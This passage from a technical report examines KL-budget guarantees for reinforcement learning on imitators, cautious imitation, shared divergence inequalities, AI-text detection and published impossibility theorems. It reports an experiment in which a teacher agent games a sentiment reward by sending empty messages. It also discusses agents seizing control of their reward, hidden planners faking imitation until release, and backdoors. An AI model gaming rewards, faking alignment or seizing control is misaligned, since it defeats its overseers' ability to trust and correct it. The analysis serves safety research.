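This covers everything the agent does after E, however long it runs. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total would be 693 nats. An agent allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token would be allowed that much over 69,300 tokens. It could also copy the imitator until E happened and keep its whole allowance for the switch.

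The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within the budget, and whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues find it plausible that an agent acting in the real world could permanently secure the highest reward only by taking control of how its reward is set. If so, the budget would permit a disaster that no person in the training data would have caused. A weak optimizer might never find such a policy, so the danger grows with capability.

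More training data barely helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and matters only because more data includes more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. But reaching step t for the first time is an unprecedented event, and describing it takes only about log₂ t bits, plus a small overhead. After a trillion steps that is about 40 bits, and a thousand times more data would add only 10. Many milestones have much shorter descriptions, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

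### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the teacher's side, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

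The usual method, a fixed penalty per token, was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The experiments therefore used a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of a possible 1. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small to force silence throughout, but the teacher used nearly all of it making silence more likely.

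GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the episode with the same total divergence budget halved the average divergence per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long task, because an agent may need to diverge only once to change its behavior and can then continue the new behavior without diverging further.

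The experiment supports one part of the theory, that reinforcement learning can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow with only a small KL divergence from the original imitator. It leaves other parts untested. In the theorem, the bad policy is simple to describe because it is optimal for a simple reward, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event.

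No one measured how far the agent had moved from real people. Cohen and colleagues reason that surely fewer than one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If so, the agent was more than 10 nats from the source of the data while staying within 10 nats of the model. Their estimate seems likely to hold for real conversations, but web text also includes broken transcripts with missing lines, and nobody has counted those.

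### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a repair from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The paper describes an imitator that acts only to the extent that all plausible models of the person agree. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

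Suppose two models remain. One gives "buy" 70% and "sell" 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator buys with probability 50%, sells with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

They prove that the chance of the person's true policy ever dropping out of the plausible set is at most α/w, where w is the weight that policy had at the start. As long as the true policy stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so it never does anything on its own that the person would never do.

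A second theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If A is the number of possible actions, the expected total over all time satisfies

sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ S, where S = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The person may have to answer questions forever, but less and less often. The third theorem covers events that are merely unlikely under the person. If an event within the first t steps has probability p when the person acts throughout, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true policy is in the plausible set is at most

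t²S / (ln(t²S / 27p) − a smaller correction)³

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With 12 unknown probabilities, there are 3¹² (531,441) possible models, all equally likely at first. There are 17 actions, including doing nothing, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities.

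In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Clients want a recommendation at three steps in eight, so it handled roughly 96% of recommendations alone. The theorems give very different results for the same example:

| What the theorem limits | Result in the toy example |
|---|---|
| Chance that the true policy ever leaves the plausible set | At most 5.3 in a billion |
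| Sum of cubed probabilities of asking | At most 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ (vacuous) |
| Chance of an event that is unlikely under the person | Below 1 only if p is under about e^(−6×10¹⁹) |

An imitator that asked at every step would satisfy the second limit for the first 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The threshold in the last row comes from the cube root of t²S, 6.2 × 10¹⁹, which the logarithm has to exceed before the bound falls below 1. Written as a decimal, the required p would have about 27 billion billion zeros after the point. No possible event in the example is that unlikely, because even the least likely possible run has a probability of about e^(−235,000).

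The third theorem is this weak partly because the limit on requests is so loose. It implies only that the expected number of requests in a run is at most 6.2 × 10¹⁹, although a run of 32,768 steps can't contain more than 32,768. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof exists. The experimental results are encouraging, but 20 runs without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14%.

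By the first theorem, if a client always wants a Michelin star, the chance that the imitator ever recommends a restaurant without one is at most about 5 in a billion. For things the person would never do, this is a much stronger guarantee than the other imitation methods provide.

### Repairing the KL guarantee, and what it costs

Cohen and colleagues suggest using this cautious imitator as the base policy for reinforcement learning. While the true policy is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator gives every action at most the probability that the person does. Lowering the base probabilities can only raise the KL divergence, so

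KL(agent ‖ person) ≤ KL(agent ‖ cautious imitator)

A budget measured from the imitator is then also valid when measured from the person. If the person would never take some action, an agent with a finite budget can't take it either. The trick of waiting for an unprecedented event also stops working, because a model that switches to maximizing reward can only lower the probabilities of actions, and the true model rules out whatever the person wouldn't do. The change replaces the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

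With the repair, a KL budget works only as well as it would with a perfect copy of the person. Its limits on harms that the person occasionally causes are still weak, and its guarantee is strong only for actions the person never takes.

The guarantee also assumes that the person's true policy is exactly one of the models. Including more models makes this more likely, but each model then starts with less weight. To keep α/w small, the developer has to lower α, which leaves more models in the plausible set and makes the imitator ask for help more often. A long initial period of demonstrations can help by raising the true model's weight before the imitator starts to act. But nobody knows that weight for a real person, so choosing α would involve guessing.

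No practical version exists yet. Cohen and colleagues mention that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. Models trained on similar data could easily make the same mistake, and if they all wrongly give an action a high probability, the minimum across them is high too.

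The agent also needs a person available to answer its questions. In a new situation, the models may disagree so much that no policy stays within the budget, and the agent then has to stop or ask. New situations are common in the work that people most want capable systems to do, and a system that acts thousands of times faster than a person could spend most of its time waiting for answers, even if it asks only occasionally.

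In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a related method for a setting that responds differently from the one in the demonstrations, such as an icy road instead of a dry one. They note that ordinary imitation guarantees "become vacuous under even modest dynamics shift". Their system follows one policy that fits all the demonstrations, compares it at each step with a small set of others that also fit, and stops at the first disagreement. They prove that it rarely stops in the original setting and that, in the new one, it does almost as well as the expert until it stops.

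The method needs recordings of the expert in the new setting, but they only have to show the situations, not the expert's actions, so dashcam footage from a new city would be enough. With the same ln M of 1,000 and a 5% chance of failure, limiting both the stopping rate and the relative extra cost to about 12% takes 100 million recorded runs in each setting, according to the paper's formula. Stopping must also be safe, which is true of a car that can pull over but not of a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

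### Is pure imitation safe?

If the danger comes from optimizing beyond an imitator, a developer could use the imitator alone. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity go extinct would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and more capable systems should imitate people more accurately.

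This is compatible with the theorem about KL budgets. If programs that switch to maximizing reward hold 2^(−1,000) of an imitator's weight, sampling from the imitator would produce their behavior about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts, which is too rare to matter. But reinforcement learning that favors the behavior can make it nearly certain with a KL divergence of 693 nats from the imitator.

Most of the paper responds to six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway. One is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first from examples of the second. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data contain plenty of human behavior that is clearly not optimal, and that a system able to take over the world should be able to tell optimal behavior from human behavior.

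Cohen and Hutter also consider an argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, that training might produce a hidden planner with its own goals. The planner would imitate people well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goals after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting people doesn't require the planner to have any concept of a world that continues after the next training update. They also say that the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation, which a constant "yes" could do equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They concede that this second reply is not a "knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built. The replies make the scenario look less likely, but both are informal and neither quantifies the risk.

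A more basic objection is that the absence of anyone who has controlled humanity is weak evidence of what a person, or a faithful copy of one, would do with such power. The obvious explanation is that nobody has been able to take control, and some people would surely have tried if they could. Defenders can reply that people usually gain power gradually, most lose interest in more wealth long before they could dominate the world, and hardly anyone wants everyone dead. The last point seems right, but it supports the claim about extinction better than any claim about tyranny.

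The objection matters more as imitators become more useful. A single copy of an ordinary person, working at human speed, has about as little ability to seize control as that person does. A million copies working day and night at a hundred times that speed would face a situation that no person in the training data has faced, so each would have to extrapolate, and the guarantees for imitation are weakest in new situations. Even if every copy behaved exactly as a person would, a harm that occurs once in a million tasks would happen regularly.

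Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train through reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burden on imitators. Today's leading language models start as imitators but then go through reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't cover them.

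The cautious base policy also offers no easy way to exceed people by a wide margin. Cohen and colleagues write that their paper "has no roadmap to A+ performance", and they aim for results that are decently superhuman without being catastrophic. Readers who discussed the result on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much this gives up. One argued that an agent able to extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal human behavior too. Another answered that goals can be extrapolated further than behavior, since a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that the person would never have taken. An agent with the repaired base policy can't take such steps on its own, so it couldn't produce a cure that depends on them.

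## Do these guarantees share one mathematical trade-off?

Smoothing, privacy, generalization, conformal prediction and trusted policies are studied separately, but their proofs share a step. If a bad event is rare under a reference distribution, and the system's distribution is not far from the reference, then the event can't be very common under the system's distribution either.

### The shared inequality

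The step follows from the data processing inequality, which also underlies the limit for KL budgets. As *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains, transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) uses the same transformation as the proof of the KL limit, keeping only whether the bad event happened.

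Write P for the system's distribution and Q for the reference, and let p and q be the probabilities they give to the bad event. Many measures of distance, including KL, chi-squared and total variation, average some function f of the density ratio over the reference distribution. For any such measure D, the data processing inequality gives

D(P‖Q) ≥ q f(p/q) + (1 − q) f((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The left side is the distance between the full distributions, and the right side is what remains of it after the transformation. Now choose the f that equals t − γ when the density ratio t is above some number γ, and zero otherwise. The graph of this function looks like a hockey stick, so the measure's name is the hockey-stick divergence, H(γ). The second term on the right is never negative and the first is at least p − γq, so

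p ≤ γq + H(γ)

Several earlier limits are special cases. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of actions keeps every density ratio at or below 100, so at γ = 100 the last term is zero and the harm rate is at most 100 times the trusted policy's. At γ = 1, H is the total variation distance. With γ = e^ε and H at most δ, the inequality is the definition of differential privacy. Choosing f(t) = t log t instead gives the limit for a KL budget.

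| Family | Bad event | Reference distribution | Measure of distance | What usefulness demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | The base classifier gives another label | Noise around the original image, compared with noise around the shifted one | Hockey-stick | Less noise, to keep fine detail, which moves the two apart |
| Differential privacy | An attacker says "yes, her record was there" | The output without her record | Hockey-stick at γ = e^ε | A large ratio for facts found in only one record |
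| Generalization bounds | Training error is misleadingly low | A model drawn from the prior without seeing the data | Density ratio or KL | A longer code, as the model learns more |
| Conformal prediction | The answer set misses the truth | A new case like the calibration cases | Total variation | Work on tasks missing from the calibration set |
| Trusted policy | Harm | The trusted policy's actions | Density ratio, chi-squared or KL | Actions that the trusted policy rarely takes |

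Liu and colleagues cover generalization and differential privacy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing in much the same terms, as two overlapping distributions passed through a classifier. The rows for conformal prediction and trusted policies, and the whole last column, are this report's synthesis and not a published result.

The choice of γ can decide whether a certificate holds. Suppose σ is 0.5, the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "dog", and the attacker shifts the image by 0.6. Total variation (γ = 1) limits the share of other labels to 55%, which is too high for a certificate. With γ at about 2.3, the limit is 47%, the same as Cohen and colleagues' exact formula gives, so "dog" keeps its majority. Liu and colleagues show that q and the divergence alone can't give a better limit on p. When such a guarantee is loose, the cause is the choice of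 measure or a poor estimate of the divergence.

### Pixels as private records

A theorem connects smoothing and differential privacy. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or an early layer of the network, enough to satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for any two images that differ by less than a chosen size. The rest of the network only processes the noisy result, and later processing can't weaken differential privacy, so the proof doesn't depend on how those layers work.

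They also proved that average scores between 0 and 1 obey the same inequality as probabilities. An attack can therefore cut the top label's average score from pA to no less than (pA − δ)/e^ε, and raise the runner-up's from pB to no more than e^ε × pB + δ. The answer can't change if

pA > e^(2ε) × pB + (1 + e^ε) × δ

A privacy budget ε that gives weak privacy for a person's record also gives a weak certificate for an image. With δ at zero and an ε of 2, the top label has to score about 55 times as high as the runner-up for the prediction to be certified. With an ε of 8, it has to score about 9 million times as high.

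PixelDP's radii were much smaller than they needed to be. For σ = 0.5 and label probabilities of 99% and 1%, the standard formula for private Gaussian noise gives a radius of about 0.28, while Cohen and colleagues' proof gives 1.16. A single pair (ε, δ) records H at only one value of γ, but the exact radius depends on the whole curve. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) recovered Cohen and colleagues' result from Gaussian differential privacy, which keeps the whole curve. It then applied the privacy-accounting rule for combining repeated releases. With this rule, a defence can examine a noisy image several times and use earlier looks to guide later ones, for example by finding the object first and then studying it. The noise levels affect the radius only through the sum of their 1/σ² values, so two looks at σ = 0.71 give the same radius as one at 0.5.

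Exact tests become too complicated to work out when an attacker can tamper with the training data as well as the input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) therefore returns to general divergences to build its certificates automatically.

PixelDP limits the influence of pixels in the image being classified, while DP-SGD limits the influence of records in the training data, so a classifier with one of these guarantees doesn't automatically have the other.

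### Does usefulness push the distributions apart?

The inequality has no term for usefulness. A trade-off arises only if a better system has to be further from the reference and q doesn't fall enough to compensate.

A guarantee that keeps a system close to a trusted policy, such as a trader's, conflicts directly with capability, because the system can improve on the trader only by acting differently. Privacy conflicts with capability in fewer cases. Recalling a fact that appears in only one record requires a large density ratio. Recalling a fact that appears in thousands of records does not, because it barely depends on any one of them.

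Smoothing is a mixed case. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) points out that smoothing rules out some classifiers a network could otherwise represent. Suppose one breed of dog occupies a strip of width w along some line through the space of images, with another breed on both sides. Once the noise level σ exceeds about 0.74w, more than half of the noisy copies fall outside the strip, even for an image at its centre. The smoothed classifier then never predicts the first breed anywhere on that line. Wider strips can still be recognised at the same noise level, so the loss depends on how fine the distinctions are.

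In conformal prediction, the new cases become less like the calibration cases when a system takes on new kinds of task, but not when it only becomes more accurate on familiar cases.

Generalization bounds behave differently because q can shrink. Written as a probability, the compression bound for an L-bit file and n examples is

chance of being misled by more than t ≤ 2^L × e^(−2nt²)

The first factor limits the density ratio between the trained model and the prior, and the second limits q. For a language model, the first factor is extremely large, but the second falls exponentially with the number of examples. If the code and the dataset double in length together, the limit is at least as good at the same t. A trusted policy has no such second factor. Its q is the trader's own harm rate, and recording more of the trader's work gives a more precise estimate of that rate but doesn't lower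 it.

The five families therefore share an inequality but not a single trade-off. Capability and safety conflict most clearly when the system has to do things the reference rarely does, and when collecting more data can't make the bad event rarer under the reference.

### Moving along a curve, or moving the curve

With fixed data and computing power, a developer chooses a point on a trade-off curve between usefulness and the strength of the guarantee. In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ sets that point, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The corresponding parameter is ε in differential privacy, q in quantilizers, and the target coverage in conformal prediction.

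More resources or better methods can improve the whole trade-off curve, as diffusion denoisers did for smoothing and larger datasets do for private training. Dataset size also explains why Lotfi and colleagues found weaker bounds for larger language models while Finzi and colleagues found stronger ones. Only Finzi and colleagues increased the size of the dataset along with the model.

A trusted policy's curve is harder to shift. If a designer wants ten times as much selection at the same permitted risk, the trusted policy has to be ten times safer. A team that checks every trade might be that safe, but only if its members catch harms that the single trader missed. By the rule of three, confirming that their harm rate is at most one in ten million would take about 30 million tasks completed without harm.

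A better trade-off curve also doesn't guarantee a safer system, because the developer can use the whole gain to make the system more useful. For example, private training on twice as much data can produce a more accurate model at the same ε, or a similarly accurate model at a lower ε.

### When the guarantee needs a distance

Detectors of AI-written text work only if AI text and human text differ, so the problem for them is a small divergence rather than the usual large one.

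Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit from the total variation distance, TV, between the two kinds of text. Treat "the detector flags this text" as the event. The γ = 1 case of the inequality then says that the share of AI text caught is at most the share of human text wrongly flagged plus TV. The AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. Adding up the limit over all false positive rates therefore gives the same bound that applied to probes for test prompts:

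AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875. The limit falls to 0.68 at a TV of 0.2, and to 0.5 at a TV of zero, which is no better than guessing. To catch more than 90% of AI text while flagging less than 1% of human text, a detector needs a TV above 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues then assumed that more advanced language models are closer to human text, which would make detection steadily harder. As evidence, they showed that larger networks came closer to the true distribution in an artificial language with three-token sequences. Larger versions of GPT-2 also seemed closer to web text, but the researchers had replaced every token with one of five group labels to make the distance measurable. Transforming the data this way can shrink the distance but cannot increase it, so the true TV could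 have stayed high, or even risen, while the measured TV fell.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that a detector often has more than one sample. As the number of independent samples from the same source grows, the total variation distance (TV) between the two possible sources approaches 1 exponentially fast. If TV is 0.1 for one post, the best possible AUROC is about 0.6, but on the order of 1/TV², or 100, posts from the same account can make detection reliable. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), joining unrelated posts by one author helps even though they don't form a coherent text. A long document gives a similar advantage because small differences add up over its sentences, just as a small KL divergence per token adds up over an agent's task. None of this helps a teacher who has only one short essay from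 each student.

So far, detectors have usually needed only one text to tell AI writing from human writing, and they have improved as models have become more capable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one document at a time and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The share caught minus the share wrongly flagged can't exceed TV, so the TV distance for this mix of texts must be about 0.97 or more, apart from sampling error. Across 61 models, accuracy at judging who wrote a text and who supplied its ideas correlated at 0.94 with general capability.

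One reason is that developers train models to be useful, which is a different goal from sounding like a typical person. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the most accurate detectors also showed most clearly how post-training had changed a model's writing.

AI text is harder to detect when the model is asked to imitate someone. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The detectors missed at most 1% of AI passages written from a plain request, but between 10% and 18% when the models saw five passages by an author and copied the style. Pangram, one of the three, missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model trained specifically to imitate could be even harder to detect, so the prediction by Sadasivan and colleagues may still come true for such models. A perfect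 imitator would have the best possible imitation guarantee, but its text would be impossible to detect.

Some recent failures of detectors look like the predicted collapse but have another cause. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written ones. A detector trained on rewrites by Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4%, so these texts were still easily distinguishable from human ones, but by features the older detector had not learned.

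*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) reports a similar recovery with mathematical proofs. Its detector, which reads images of pages, caught 20% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs before training on any of that model's work. It caught 75% after text from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 was added, making up about 1.5% of the training data. The threshold was strict, allowing about one false alarm in 20,000 human passages.

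### Why guarantees loosen

The losses in the five families have three main causes. The sorting below is again a synthesis, and some entries could go in more than one column.

| Family | Loose proof or reporting | Limit proved for every method of its kind | Assumption that capability can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | Verifiers that run out of time; PixelDP's small radii | Smoothing's L2 radius, and its 1/√d limit for L∞ | A jailbreak is a few edits away from a known request |
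| Differential privacy | The census ε of 19.61; simple bounds for groups of records | Poor recall of facts found in one record | None about the model |
| Generalization bounds | Codes that store every parameter | Vacuous bounds if all parameter settings count alike | New tasks resemble the training data |
| Conformal prediction | Total variation bounds when the scores have not changed | No useful coverage guarantee for each individual patient | Exchangeability |
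| Trusted policy | The cautious imitator's limit on requests for help | The quantilizer's factor of 1/q | The imitator matches the person in new situations |

Loose proofs are the most hopeful cause, because a better proof can strengthen the guarantee without changing the system, as happened with the census release. Better codes similarly strengthened generalization guarantees, but the developer also has to train a new student model.

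For smoothing, a counterexample from Cohen and colleagues proves that no method can certify a larger radius using only the label probabilities. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) restates it. A verifier that also uses the network's weights may certify a larger radius. The quantilizer's limit likewise assumes that nobody knows which actions cause the harm, since a designer who could identify some of them could forbid them. These limits are permanent for a given kind of information, so getting past them requires learning more about the system or accepting a weaker guarantee.

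Broken assumptions are the most dangerous cause of weakening, because the number on the certificate stays the same even when the guarantee no longer holds. Differential privacy is the least exposed, because its theorem holds however capable the model is. Conformal prediction and guarantees based on imitation are the most exposed, because people use capable systems for new tasks, where the assumptions may not hold.

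Repairing a text detector can increase its false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model version, and counted a text as AI-written if any of them flagged it. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but the share of human abstracts wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to 11.9%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false alarms at 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

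They also found that the more the word frequencies of two versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. The older detectors collapsed on two versions, Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, which were also the two whose word frequencies differed most from those of their nearest predecessors. This difference could serve as a warning sign, since an institution needs only a sample of a new model's rewrites to measure it and could do so as soon as the model comes out. A small difference wouldn't prove that the old detector still works, but a large one would be a good reason to stop relying on it until someone retests it.

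## Do published impossibility theorems prove that safety and capability conflict?

Each limit described so far applies to one kind of guarantee. Four works from 2025 and 2026 argue for a broader conflict between safety and capability, one that would apply to AI systems in general. Each work defines safety differently, and its conclusion depends heavily on that definition.

### Is it intractable to verify safety?

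*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) treats an AI system as a policy that gives an output for every input. A policy is perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output, and its error is the share of inputs that do lead to one. Yao represents capability as "expressiveness", the variety of functions a system can compute. He argues that as systems become more capable, society tolerates less error from them, while verifying that the error is small enough becomes intractable.

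The central theorem is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. To prove it, Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a policy that reads m bits as their values. The policy acts safely if those values make the formula true, and harmfully if they make it false, so it is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2^m settings. A fast verifier that worked for every policy could therefore quickly check whether any formula is true for all settings. Nobody knows a fast method for doing that, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

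This argument is sound, but it covers only very small error tolerances. A single harmful input out of 2^m gives an error of 2^(−m), so the proof needs a tolerance below that. It covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for systems with up to 29 input bits, and a computer can try all of their inputs, at most 537 million. From 30 bits upwards, 2^(−m) is less than one in a billion and the proof no longer applies. This contradicts Yao's claim that the one-in-a-billion tolerance of high-stakes uses is well inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. By the rule of three, about 3 billion random tests would separate a system that never fails from one that fails more than once in a billion. Classifying a system right at the limit can still be very hard, but a developer can avoid that by requiring a margin.

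Yao defends worst-case analysis because random tests don't protect against someone who searches for the one bad input. Capable systems are optimizers that seek out edge cases, so every deployment may become a worst case. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input, but coNP-completeness concerns the worst policy. It means that no fast method is likely to verify every policy, but the policy a developer has built may not be one of the hard ones. Verifying neural networks is NP-hard too, yet verifiers have succeeded on networks as large as the image classifier VGG16.

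Developers can also choose designs that are easy to verify. If the last component of a robot arm caps the speed of every movement, an engineer can prove a speed limit by checking only the cap, however complicated the network behind it. Nobody can write such a cap for "don't manipulate people" because the rule lacks a specification, which faster verification wouldn't provide. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that alignment is unsolvable, cites Yao's theorem and a similar one by Agarwal as "general worst-case results".

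Hard cases could still arise if someone deliberately hides a backdoor. Yao tries to prove that a cryptographic backdoor would survive any alignment technique that preserves capability, and that finding it would take exponential effort. But the policy in the proof misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. A backdoor triggered by only one secret input would be far harder to find, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

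### Are safe policies vanishingly rare?

Yao also claims that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume, and that training would therefore almost never reach one. Yao assigns each network a safety margin, counts the network as safe if the margin is at least some threshold, and notes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the threshold. But continuity implies that a network whose margin is above the threshold stays above it under any small enough change. If the threshold is 0.1 and the network's margin is 0.2, all networks close enough to it also have margins above 0.1, and together they fill a positive volume.

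Yao's own experiment illustrates the error. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If the set of such policies had zero volume, the sample should have included none. Another theorem extends the zero-volume claim to every tolerance above zero, but its proof assumes that a looser tolerance admits fewer policies, when it admits more. At a tolerance of 100%, every policy passes, so the theorem can't be true.

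A separate argument is based on the number of possible functions. With m input bits there are 2^(2^m) possible yes-or-no functions, and Yao assumes that exactly one is safe. For m = 10, that is one in about 10^308. But the paper's definition of expressiveness uses m inputs, not m bits, and ten inputs allow only 1,024 functions. The assumption of a single safe function is also unrealistic, because most questions have many harmless answers.

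Even if the count were right, a rare function isn't necessarily hard to find. Only one of the 2^(2^m) functions correctly tells whether an m-bit number is even, but a programmer can write it in one line. Training also doesn't pick functions at random.

### Undecidability and systems that rewrite themselves

Some results sound stronger because they claim that a problem is undecidable, not just intractable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Again, the limit applies to deciding the question for every program, and some individual programs are easy to check. For example, a program that only prints a zero clearly stops, even though no algorithm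 can determine for every program whether it will stop.

Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that undecidability does not apply to AI systems if developers restrict them to finite designs that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, although the check may take too long to be feasible, but replies that a general system may rewrite itself. No algorithm can tell, for every system, whether its next version will still be safe.

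A developer could respond by rejecting any rewrite without a proof of safety. This would also block some safe improvements that nobody can prove safe, so the developer would lose some capability. Gumbau Mezquita lists this approach among several that give up generality, speed or exactness. The theorem doesn't show how large the loss would be.

### A program that its checker can't approve

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system can have at most two of the three properties in the title. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A group of people trust it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. An earlier version of the paper called accuracy "safety" and human-level reasoning "artificial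 general intelligence".

Suppose a system A checks whether programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. G then runs forever if A outputs "it stops", and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

The answer "it stops" would therefore be false, so an accurate A can never give it. This means G does stop. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can quickly work this out, but A can't give that answer.

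In this simple version, a person could skip the reasoning and just run G. In the full proof, which also covers systems that behave randomly or may never finish, G accepts any program together with a record of A's reasoning about it, and runs the program if the record ends in "it stops". Nobody could test all of these inputs, because there are infinitely many. A short proof that G always stops has to assume that A is right about all of those programs, and someone who trusts A can assume this.

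The argument therefore depends on trusting A. People have proved only that G stops if A is accurate, and A could say the same without contradicting itself. To conclude that G stops, people must also assume that A is accurate, which may be wrong. A second AI system that made this assumption could approve G just as easily, so the theorem shows a difference between a system and anyone who trusts it, whether human or machine. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior in general. They also point out that retraining A to handle G doesn't help for long, because the new version has a G of its own.

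The result also holds when computations have a time limit. For any limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that doesn't stop within T steps. People who trust A have a short proof that it doesn't, but an accurate A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

They also prove a version about harm. A program uses A to check whether the program itself is harmless, and does something harmful only if A approves it. An accurate A withholds approval, so the program is harmless. A has failed to approve a harmless program, but this is the right kind of error for a safety checker because nobody gets hurt.

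The theorem defines safety as accuracy, which makes it sound more alarming than it is. Under that definition, a system that correctly explained how to make a poison would be safe, as would one that always answered "don't know", but getting the date of a battle wrong would make a system unsafe.

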